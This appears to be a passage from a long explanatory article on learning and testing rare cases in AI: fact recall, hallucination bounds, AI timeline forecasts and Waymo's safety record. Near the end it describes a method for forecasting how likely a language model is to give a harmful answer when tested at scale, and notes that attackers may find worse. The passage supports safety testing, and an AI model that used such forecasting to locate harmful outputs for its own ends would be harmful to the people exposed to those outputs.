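Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so researchers often use an entity's popularity to estimate how often it appears there. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4's recall was 34 percent for entities of low and medium popularity and 47 percent for the most popular ones. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose with popularity from 35 to 47 percent, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 9 percent at every level.

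A model may have learned a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. They gave the model the text leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. They also asked it four questions about each fact. Two of these were in reverse, such as asking which band played its first concert at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

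GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts in their original context, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 percent of them. Models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, but they were often more than 25 points less likely to answer questions about the rare facts correctly. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, so these results may not apply to facts found only in obscure documents.

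For more obscure facts, model size still matters a great deal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The choice of questions may have strengthened this pattern, because Li dropped any that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

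*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a similar difference on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers to 5.5 percent of the questions on average, compared with 52.4 percent for the best model with more than a trillion parameters. That model has far fewer than the 10¹⁵ parameters that Kandpal and colleagues projected, but the questions differ too much from theirs to test the projection.

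### Why rare groups require memorisation

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that when many groups of inputs are rare, a learner has to memorise individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 photographs of animals. Half of all photographs, both in training and in use, show common species. The other half show 50,000 rare species, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a given photograph.

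| Times a rare species appears in training | Number of species | Share of all new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18,400 | 18.4 percent |
| Once | 18,400 | 18.4 percent |
| Twice or more | 13,200 | 13.2 percent |

A learner that ignores one-off examples because they might be errors will usually fail on the species it saw once, which make up 18.4 percent of new photographs. If it memorises those examples, it can recognise similar-looking photographs of the same species. In Feldman's definition, a learner memorises an example if it gives the right label after training on it but probably would not have done so without it.

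A learner that memorises all its one-off examples memorises the mislabelled ones too. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation, points out that during training a mislabelled photograph looks the same as a single good photograph of a rare species. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. But memorising could help with more than the memorised cases, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can use memorised rare examples in new combinations.

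### Estimating what the data have missed

In the animal example, 18,400 of the 100,000 photographs, or 18.4 percent, showed a species that appeared only once. That is also the chance that the next photograph shows a species missing from the training set. The Good-Turing estimator, which Good published in 1953, uses this relationship to estimate how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of fact, and 200 of them state a fact that occurs only once. The estimate is that 200/1,000, or 20 percent, of the next statements from the same source will state new facts. The reason is that if we pick one of the 1,000 statements at random and treat it as the next one, there is a 20 percent chance that none of the other 999 states the same fact.

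Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points here. The 3/p rule requires the probability of one particular event, but the Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of everything not yet seen, without identifying any of it.

Kalai and Vempala used the estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to set a lower limit on how often some language models state falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch, which nobody could work out from other facts. They also assume the model is calibrated, so about 30 percent of the statements to which it gives a 30 percent chance are true.

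If 20 percent of the facts that come up are new, a calibrated model must assign about 20 percent of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones that sound just as plausible, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. For large datasets, the rate of false statements is therefore at least roughly the share of facts seen once, minus a measure of the model's miscalibration. If that share is 20 percent and the miscalibration is 5 points, the model would make false statements at least 15 percent of the time.

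*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship between these three quantities and found that its form varied considerably with the model and the data. The relationship is therefore more useful as a qualitative guide than as a formula for predicting error rates. The limit also does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as the sum of two numbers, because a model can work them out without having seen them.

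### How many exposures a fact needs

The Good-Turing estimate counts a fact as seen after one appearance, but networks usually need more than one exposure to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained small language models on invented biographies and showed them each fact 1,000 times. The models learned almost all the facts until they reached a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. An organisation's founding year takes about 9 bits to store, so a model with a billion parameters could store roughly 220 million such years if it stored nothing else.

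Later experiments tested fewer exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models with 360 million parameters improved rapidly on multiple-choice questions about invented facts up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models trained on natural text with inserted biographies rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. If a fact has probability p, a model has to read about 100/p statements to see it 100 times, about 33 times as many as it needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once.

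The number of exposures a model needs also depends on how developers train it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* compares ordinary training with a method that saves computing resources by storing numbers in only four bits. By the end of training, recall of facts seen about 32 times was 17 percentage points lower with four-bit training. The usual test of average error could not detect this gap because it contained none of the inserted facts.

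Stating a fact in different ways is more useful than repeating the same sentence, according to research reviewed in *Facts in Stats* (2025). In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement often gave roughly the right answer when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others, but they gave fully correct answers less often than models trained on varied examples.

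### Facts that must be seen and facts that can be found

The number of exposures matters most for arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthplace, which a model cannot work out from other people's birthplaces. A combination that follows a rule may need no exposures of its own. Once GPT-J was given eight examples of converting decades to years, its accuracy hardly depended on how common the number was, probably because the task only requires adding a zero.

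*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for images. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. But the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam, so a model cannot learn "before" this way.

Search tools reduce how often an arbitrary fact must appear in training data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose greatly, most of all on rare questions. With search, a fact that would otherwise have to appear dozens or hundreds of times in training may need to appear in only one document, as long as the search finds that document and the model can understand it.

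Search can also fail on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues' keyword search found the right passage somewhat less often for rare facts than for common ones. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes a larger problem with neural search systems, which compare learned representations of a question and a document. On simple questions about people, places and things, these systems do much worse than keyword search, and they work well mainly when the person, place or thing was common in their own training data.

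## Forecasts built on scaling formulas and on worst-case bounds

An exposure count applies to one fact at a time, and nobody could list every fact and skill that a job requires. Forecasters have therefore looked for a single formula that gives the amount of training needed to reach a capability threshold, a stated level of performance such as automating a job. Some extrapolate from average error, while some critics of AI use worst-case theorems to argue that no realistic amount of training would be enough. Both approaches have to infer a particular ability from a general formula, and rare combinations of inputs are a hard test of that inference.

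### Biological anchors

An influential forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to how large such a model might be. Her main formula is

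training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

| Term | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| P | Parameters in the model | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| K·P^α | Data points needed for training | about 10¹³ |
| H | Subjective seconds of experience per data point | 1 second to 32 years |

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as the three or four words a person reads in that time. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and she set F ten times higher to allow for the designs available in 2020. Networks of the time performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter on each pass through the network, and she expected a model working at human speed to make 0.1 to 10 passes per second. These figures give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central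 value is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

Multiplying F by 10¹³ data points gives 10²⁹ operations for each second of H. Cotra used three ranges for H, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The median requirements were about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ operations. These are 3 to 30 times what the central values give, probably because she combined wide probability distributions instead of single numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 10³² and 10³⁷ for the shortest and longest ranges in its overview of the report. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the work, that the estimates were "very much in flux".

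Her other anchors ranged from the computation in one human childhood (a median of about 10²⁸ operations) to that in all of animal evolution (10⁴¹). She weighted the anchors, projected how quickly computation would become affordable, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

### Where the exponent came from

The exponent α determines how fast the data requirement grows with model size. In Part 2 of the report, Cotra started from learning theory, where many results imply that α is 1. The formula for finite lists of rules shows why. If each parameter takes 16 bits to store, a network with P parameters can represent at most 2^(16P) different rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11P, so about 11P/ε examples are enough for an error rate of ε if one of the rules is right.

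With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and an error rate of 1 percent, this guarantee requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ examples, roughly 30,000 times Cotra's central value. She took only the exponent from theory, as a weak starting point, and set the level from measurements of real networks.

Those measurements disagreed. OpenAI's 2020 experiments on language models gave an α of 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and an earlier study of several kinds of supervised learning gave 1.39. Cotra gave the OpenAI figures more weight because they concern the data needed to reach a target accuracy, while the earlier study measured the data needed to prevent overfitting. She settled on 0.8, with wide uncertainty.

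Raising α from 0.8 to 1 while K stays fixed multiplies the data requirement by P^0.2, or about 800. But researchers fit K and α to the same networks, so changing one usually means changing the other. If K is adjusted so that the formula still gives the original data requirement for a model with a trillion parameters, the higher exponent multiplies the requirement for the transformative model, which is 300 times as large, by only 300^0.2, or about 3.

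The level of a scaling formula can matter more than its exponent. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to parameters and recommended about 21 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters. Cotra's central assumption for that size had been about 160 billion data points. Adopting the study's exponent and level raises her median requirement roughly 300-fold, and nearly all of the increase comes from the level. Her report is inconsistent about the level, since one worked example uses K = 1,700, which implies about 60 times her central number of data points for the transformative model.

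The Chinchilla ratio gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data, but Cotra asked how much data a model needs for a particular ability.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra considered the effective horizon length, H, to be her largest source of uncertainty. H is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. A language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon can be about a second. The horizon for running a company may be years, because it can take that long to learn whether a decision was good.

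Cotra thought a transformative model might need long horizons because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. She expected that developers would have to train a model to become a better learner. Evolution made animals better learners in a similar way, and it took about a generation to test each change.

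She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward actions that usually lead to good results later, and a model may learn long tasks by combining short steps. Some long-term behaviour is simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota won games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about 2 minutes, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

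A realistic task mixes skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20 percent.

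*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review from Epoch, tentatively concludes, on evidence it calls weak, that forecasters cannot use horizon length in practice to estimate training requirements. Measuring it takes careful experiments that even leading laboratories have got wrong. Developers can also train mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so multiplying the whole data requirement by the longest horizon overestimates the data needed.

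Researchers have measured the effect in a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits, varying the learning algorithm's horizon, or how far ahead it looked. The number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. For example, if the fixed amount is 1,000 samples and each step adds one, lengthening the horizon from 10 to 100 steps raises the total from 1,010 to 1,100, whereas Cotra's formula would multiply it by ten. The experiment did not cover sparse rewards, which could raise the requirement again.

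The definition of H takes rare combinations into account. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra listing inputs that are "very rare but very important to performance" among the reasons for a long horizon. If a change to a model matters only for a combination that occurs in one of every million one-second inputs, the model must process an average of a million seconds of data, or about 12 days, to encounter it once. For that skill alone, H would be at the boundary between her medium and long ranges.

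A combination that occurs once in a million data points does not make the whole training run a million times longer, because the model learns other things from the data in between. A run of 10¹³ one-second data points would contain that combination about ten million times. It would contain a particular set of six unusual values, with a probability of 10⁻¹², only about ten times. Whether a training run of the forecast size covers a rare combination therefore depends on how rare the combination is, which an average value of H does not show.

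### What later assessments found

By 2026 a median date in the 2050s looked much too late to most forecasters, and in 2022 Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but that she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on one study of how much less computation newer image networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, but efficiency had improved faster on harder tasks.

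This and smaller errors in the same direction meant that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A later version of the model, with corrected growth rates, gives a date of about 2030.

None of this tests the data formula, and even an accurate forecast date would be weak evidence for it. When effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, an 800-fold error in the data requirement shifts the date by less than three years, and the whole gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations shifts it by only about seven. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about sample complexity and still get the date nearly right.

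The retrospective also rules out horizons of seconds, on the grounds that existing systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. That confuses the length of tasks a model can complete with Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR (2026) estimates this length at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A model that learned mostly from one-second feedback might still complete tasks that take people hours, so METR's results can't show which of Cotra's ranges was right.

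### From average loss to a judge's verdict

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a forecast that does not rely on biology, an idea now called the direct approach. They objected that Cotra's estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude and are hard to check against anything short of human-level AI. Their method starts from the average loss of a language model, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

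L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

with N parameters and D training tokens, as in the scaling law for adversarial training. Here E comes from the unpredictability of human writing. The rest is excess loss. It is measured in nats, units based on natural logarithms.

Excess loss determines how quickly a perfect judge could tell the model's text from a person's. Suppose the judge starts undecided and stops when 90 percent sure, at odds of 9 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.2. The judge is right nine times in ten, so the log-odds move towards the truth by (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or about 1.8, on average. Each token moves them by about the excess loss, so the number of tokens the judge needs is about 1.8 divided by the excess loss.

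A human judge misses much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a slowdown factor. The forecaster then chooses a length of text long enough that a model must be competent to pass for human throughout, and uses the scaling law to calculate the training required. Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because a model may be able to do a job without passing for human. For example, a Go program can play very well and still be easy to tell from a person.

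Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, has an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token by DeepMind's fitted formula. A perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to identify its text, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 350. The excess loss would have to fall to about 0.009 nats per token for the slower judge to need 10,000 tokens. Reaching that level would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ training tokens and 10³³ operations by the same formula.

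The required computation is extremely sensitive to the slowdown factor and the chosen length, which nobody has measured. Each doubling of the slowdown factor cuts the computation about 90-fold, and each doubling of the length raises it by the same amount. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch's staff. The range from the 15th to the 85th percentile was about 10 to 290 for the slowdown factor and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length. The range for the slowdown factor alone changes the required computation by a factor of more than a billion. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown factor by having volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90 percent sure who wrote it.

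The constants in the scaling law are also uncertain. Many researchers fit such laws to models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so D always rises in proportion to N. If a and b are nearly equal too, as they often are, the two terms shrink at almost the same rate, and researchers can estimate only their sum from the data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show that this makes A and B practically impossible to determine separately, with confidence intervals about ten times as wide. Such a fit may still predict the loss of a larger model trained at the same ratio, but it is a poor guide to how much a model of a given size would benefit from more data.

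### What average loss cannot reveal

Suppose one combination of inputs accounts for one token in a million, and the model's excess loss on it is 5 nats, which means the model gives the right continuation about 1/150 of the probability it should. This failure adds 0.000005 nats to the average loss. By DeepMind's formula, training Chinchilla on 0.01 percent less data would have raised its loss by about the same amount. A forecast of average loss therefore could not show whether a future model will have this fault.

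A judge would probably miss it too. Even a perfect judge would have to read about a million tokens on average, because the evidence arrives all at once, when the combination appears. The formula gives a lower figure of about 350,000 tokens (1.8 divided by 0.000005) because it assumes that evidence arrives in small, steady amounts. In a text of 142,000 tokens, near the top of the range Epoch's staff considered, the combination has only a 13 percent chance of appearing, so a model could pass for human at that length even if it failed on the combination every time.

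Average loss reflects rare combinations as a group. If 1 percent of tokens belonged to combinations on which a model had 5 nats of excess loss, they would add 0.05 nats to the average, a fifth of Chinchilla's excess loss. A falling average can therefore show progress on rare material in general, but two models with the same average may fail on different parts of it. In experiments with four-bit training, for example, recall of rarely seen facts dropped by 17 percentage points, and the usual test of average error did not detect the drop.

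### Forecasting task performance

Other forecasters try to predict performance on tasks directly. Within a family of language models, a few general measures of ability rise smoothly with training computation, and scores on more complicated tasks tend to follow those measures. Some forecasters model the growth of METR's time horizon as proportional to the growth of computation. OpenAI's computation for research and development and the time horizon of its agents both grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will fit this model, so the fit alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

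Forecasting a date from a trend in time horizons also requires a threshold. METR chose one month of work, or 167 hours. As of 2025, the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, would reach that threshold in 2030, and the faster trend since 2024 would reach it in 2027. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked several people what horizon an AI system would need to match the best human programmers. They usually guessed a horizon of months, but one forecaster's range extended to 1,200 years. He doubted that METR's tasks represent real work and thought that a very long horizon on them might correspond to a few months in practice.

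Such trends are no better than average loss at revealing rare failures. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model fails half the time. By the 3/N rule, even a model that completed all of 300 test tasks could fail on 1 percent of similar tasks. When one mistake in 10,000 is unacceptable, extrapolating the time horizon can't replace testing for that failure rate.

### A proof that learning is intractable, and a reply

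The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued in 2024 that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any practical method. They imagined an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can draw error-free samples of human behaviour and use any learning method. She has to find a program, within a given size limit, that behaves the way a person might, and does so noticeably more often than chance.

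Van Rooij and her colleagues proved that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. Given samples from some source, the problem is to decide whether some short program fits the source perfectly or every short program does about as badly as chance. Somebody with a fast learning method could decide this by running it on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. But the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many well-known problems whose solutions are easy to check and apparently hard to find. The researchers concluded that no fast learning method can exist.

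Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The learner in the proof has to cope with arbitrary distributions, while an AI developer needs a method that works on the behaviour people actually produce. He said that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the tendency of any particular learning system to favour some rules over others.

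Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as an argument about real AI, because a class of tasks can be intractable as a whole while many of the tasks in it are easy. Deep networks, for example, learn some versions of the random hierarchy model easily and fail on others. A theorem that covers both kinds cannot show which kind human behaviour resembles. The objection doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, though, and some parts of it may be as hard to learn as parity.

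The theorem also limits computing time rather than the number of examples. If a correct program of up to a billion bits exists, the formula for finite lists implies that about 70 billion examples are enough to pick out a program of that size with an error rate of at most 1 percent. The difficulty would be the computing time needed to find that program. Even without Guerzhoy's objection, then, the proof would not support a forecast that AI developers will run out of data.

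### When a bound supports a forecast

A lower bound for a class of tasks applies to a real task only if the real task shares whatever makes the class hard. Some real knowledge is like an arbitrary table, with no pattern to learn. Suppose a job depends on 1,000 unrelated exceptions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a training example. A network needs about 10 million random examples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing every exception at least once, and more than 100 million to see each one 100 times. A better network might need to see each exception fewer times, but it would still need about 10 million examples to have that chance of seeing them all once.

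A forecaster can treat 10 million as a minimum here only if the system learns from random samples of the job. A manual listing the exceptions, or a search tool or team that deliberately collected them, would remove the need to wait for them to appear by chance. The minimum would also no longer apply if the exceptions followed a rule.

Minimax rates for smooth functions are much less reliable as forecasts, because real functions usually have more structure than the worst-case function in the class. Even in the particle-collision experiments, where the number of dimensions was known, the worst-case exponent greatly overestimated the data needed. For a job, nobody knows the number of dimensions or whether the right answer changes smoothly with the inputs.

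Fitted scaling laws are better suited to forecasting average loss on the kind of data they were fitted to, at sizes not far beyond those tested. The example of the slower judge extrapolates to about a billion times Chinchilla's training computation, and Cotra's exponent came from models thousands of times smaller than the one she described. The further a forecast extrapolates, the more it is affected by an error in the exponent.

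To forecast rare or adversarial failures, researchers have to measure those failures directly, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for adversarial images. Forecasters could similarly build a test set of rare combinations and fit a separate curve for each frequency range. They would still need to know how many of a job's rare cases are exceptions that have to appear in a system's training data. That number also matters in the disputes of 2025 and 2026 over data for whole occupations.

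## Self-driving cars and the dispute over data for rare cases

Developers have worked longer on rare cases in driving than in almost any other job they want to automate. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Both sides of the dispute over automating other jobs cite this history. They often confuse the data a car needs to learn a rare case with the data its developer needs to prove that the car has learned it.

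### Miles needed to prove a car safe

In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this rate to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. By the 3/p rule, with p set to the human death rate per mile, the distance they would have to cover without a death is

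3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that drives this far without a death therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One death along the way would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common, and for two stricter tests.

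| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if the car is 20 percent safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the second row is much higher than in the first because measuring a rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 failures, or (1.96/0.2)². The third row gives the distance at which a car that really is 20 percent safer has an 80 percent chance of passing the test.

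*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation for a car that is 20 percent safer, and similar calculations from Mobileye and Volvo, because they use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error is small for the 11 billion miles in the table, over which about 100 deaths would occur. It matters more for a much safer car, which needs fewer miles to pass the test. For a car with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the approximation gives about 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even if nobody dies. Without the approximation, the distance is about 580 million miles.

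A safety researcher raises a different objection in the mailing list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The researcher argues that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, although no company would build one without other evidence that it is safe. The researcher would ask how much the driving adds to that evidence. For example, suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be nearly 99 percent sure of the lower rate. This conclusion depends on how well justified the initial 90 percent is.

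### Learning a rare case and proving it

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every million miles. If a network needs 100 examples to learn it, a fleet has to drive about 100 million miles to collect them, unless the developer stages the situation on a test track. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car fails in at most 1 percent of such situations, the fleet then has to handle about 300 new ones without a failure. On public roads, that takes another 300 million miles.

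A better learning algorithm reduces only the number of miles needed for training. If the network could learn from a single example, one million miles of training data would be enough on average, but the proof would still take 300 million miles. Strictly, the count of miles toward the proof also restarts whenever the developer changes the software.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but Waymo's cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine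 Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the corrected software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

The fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced its rate, because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly and nearly a year had passed since the fix. Judging the fix would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, both before and after it.

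More training data would not necessarily have prevented every incident. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

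### The safety record so far

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. If that human benchmark is accurate, the reduction is at least about 85 percent, even allowing for chance in such a small number of crashes.

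The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, provides an independent check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The table compares the IIHS figures with the headline result of a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, as reported by eWeek in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

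| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed Waymo study | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injury | 85 percent fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68 percent fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Any injury | 81 percent fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95 percent fewer |
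| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82 percent fewer |

Companies must report far smaller crashes than people report to the police, so the IIHS researchers had to judge which ones a person would have reported. They counted 22 percent of the 736 incidents they reviewed from several companies. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the counted crashes, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag. If the researchers had counted twice as many, Waymo's rate would still have been 37 percent lower than the human rate. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

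About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Its cars had 88 of these, compared with the 169 that human drivers would have had. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, so in many of the 88 crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo car. More training data for the car may not prevent many of those crashes.

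Waymo's record is too short to support firm conclusions about deaths alone. At the national rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorways and country roads.

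Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with almost no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. Remote staff can help in unusual situations, so the figures describe the cars and staff together. They show that this system is much safer than the average human driver under those conditions, but they cannot show how it would handle snow, either alone or combined with other unusual conditions. The same comparison is impossible for other companies because, according to IIHS, they do not publish their driverless mileage.

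Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, too long to wait before releasing a car. Waymo solved part of this problem by releasing its cars gradually and collecting miles in service. Its fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

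### Testing rare events without waiting for them

A simulator can make rare events common. Suppose a car crashes only in one dangerous situation, and the simulator produces that situation 1,000 times as often as real roads do. Each simulated crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash in estimating the real crash rate. Measuring that rate to within 20 percent still takes about 96 crashes, but the simulator produces 1,000 times as many crashes per mile, so 8.8 million simulated miles can replace 8.8 billion real ones.

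Estimating a self-driving car's crash rate by simulating rare situations works only if the developer knows how often each situation occurs and the simulator reproduces it accurately. If the simulated version is easier than the real one, the estimate will be too low however many miles the developer simulates. The estimate also leaves out situations that nobody thought to include, which may cause real crashes.

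Another way to reduce the test miles needed is to reconstruct real crashes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Human driving results in about one death per 92 million miles, so even a few reconstructions cover events that a test fleet would take years to encounter. But they test only the ways people crash, and a driverless car may fail in other ways. Many of these crashes also began with a speeding or drunk driver, so a driverless car that obeys speed limits will avoid starting them without any special skill.

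Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to estimate rare failures from the worst cases in a small test. A language model calculates a probability for every word it could write next, so testers can work out how likely a query is to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives it during the test. As testers try more queries, the highest probability they find rises, and its negative logarithm falls roughly as a power law.

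For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10⁻¹² chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 has halved the exponent. If each further hundredfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous of a million queries will have a 10⁻³ chance, and the most dangerous of 100 million a chance of about 3 percent.

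Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries. An error in the trend matters more the further a forecast extends. If each hundredfold increase in queries in the example cut the exponent to 60 percent of its previous value instead of 50 percent, the chance at 100 million queries would be 0.7 percent, and the forecast would be more than four times too high. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so it cannot predict what a determined attacker will find.

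### Whether other jobs need as much real-world data

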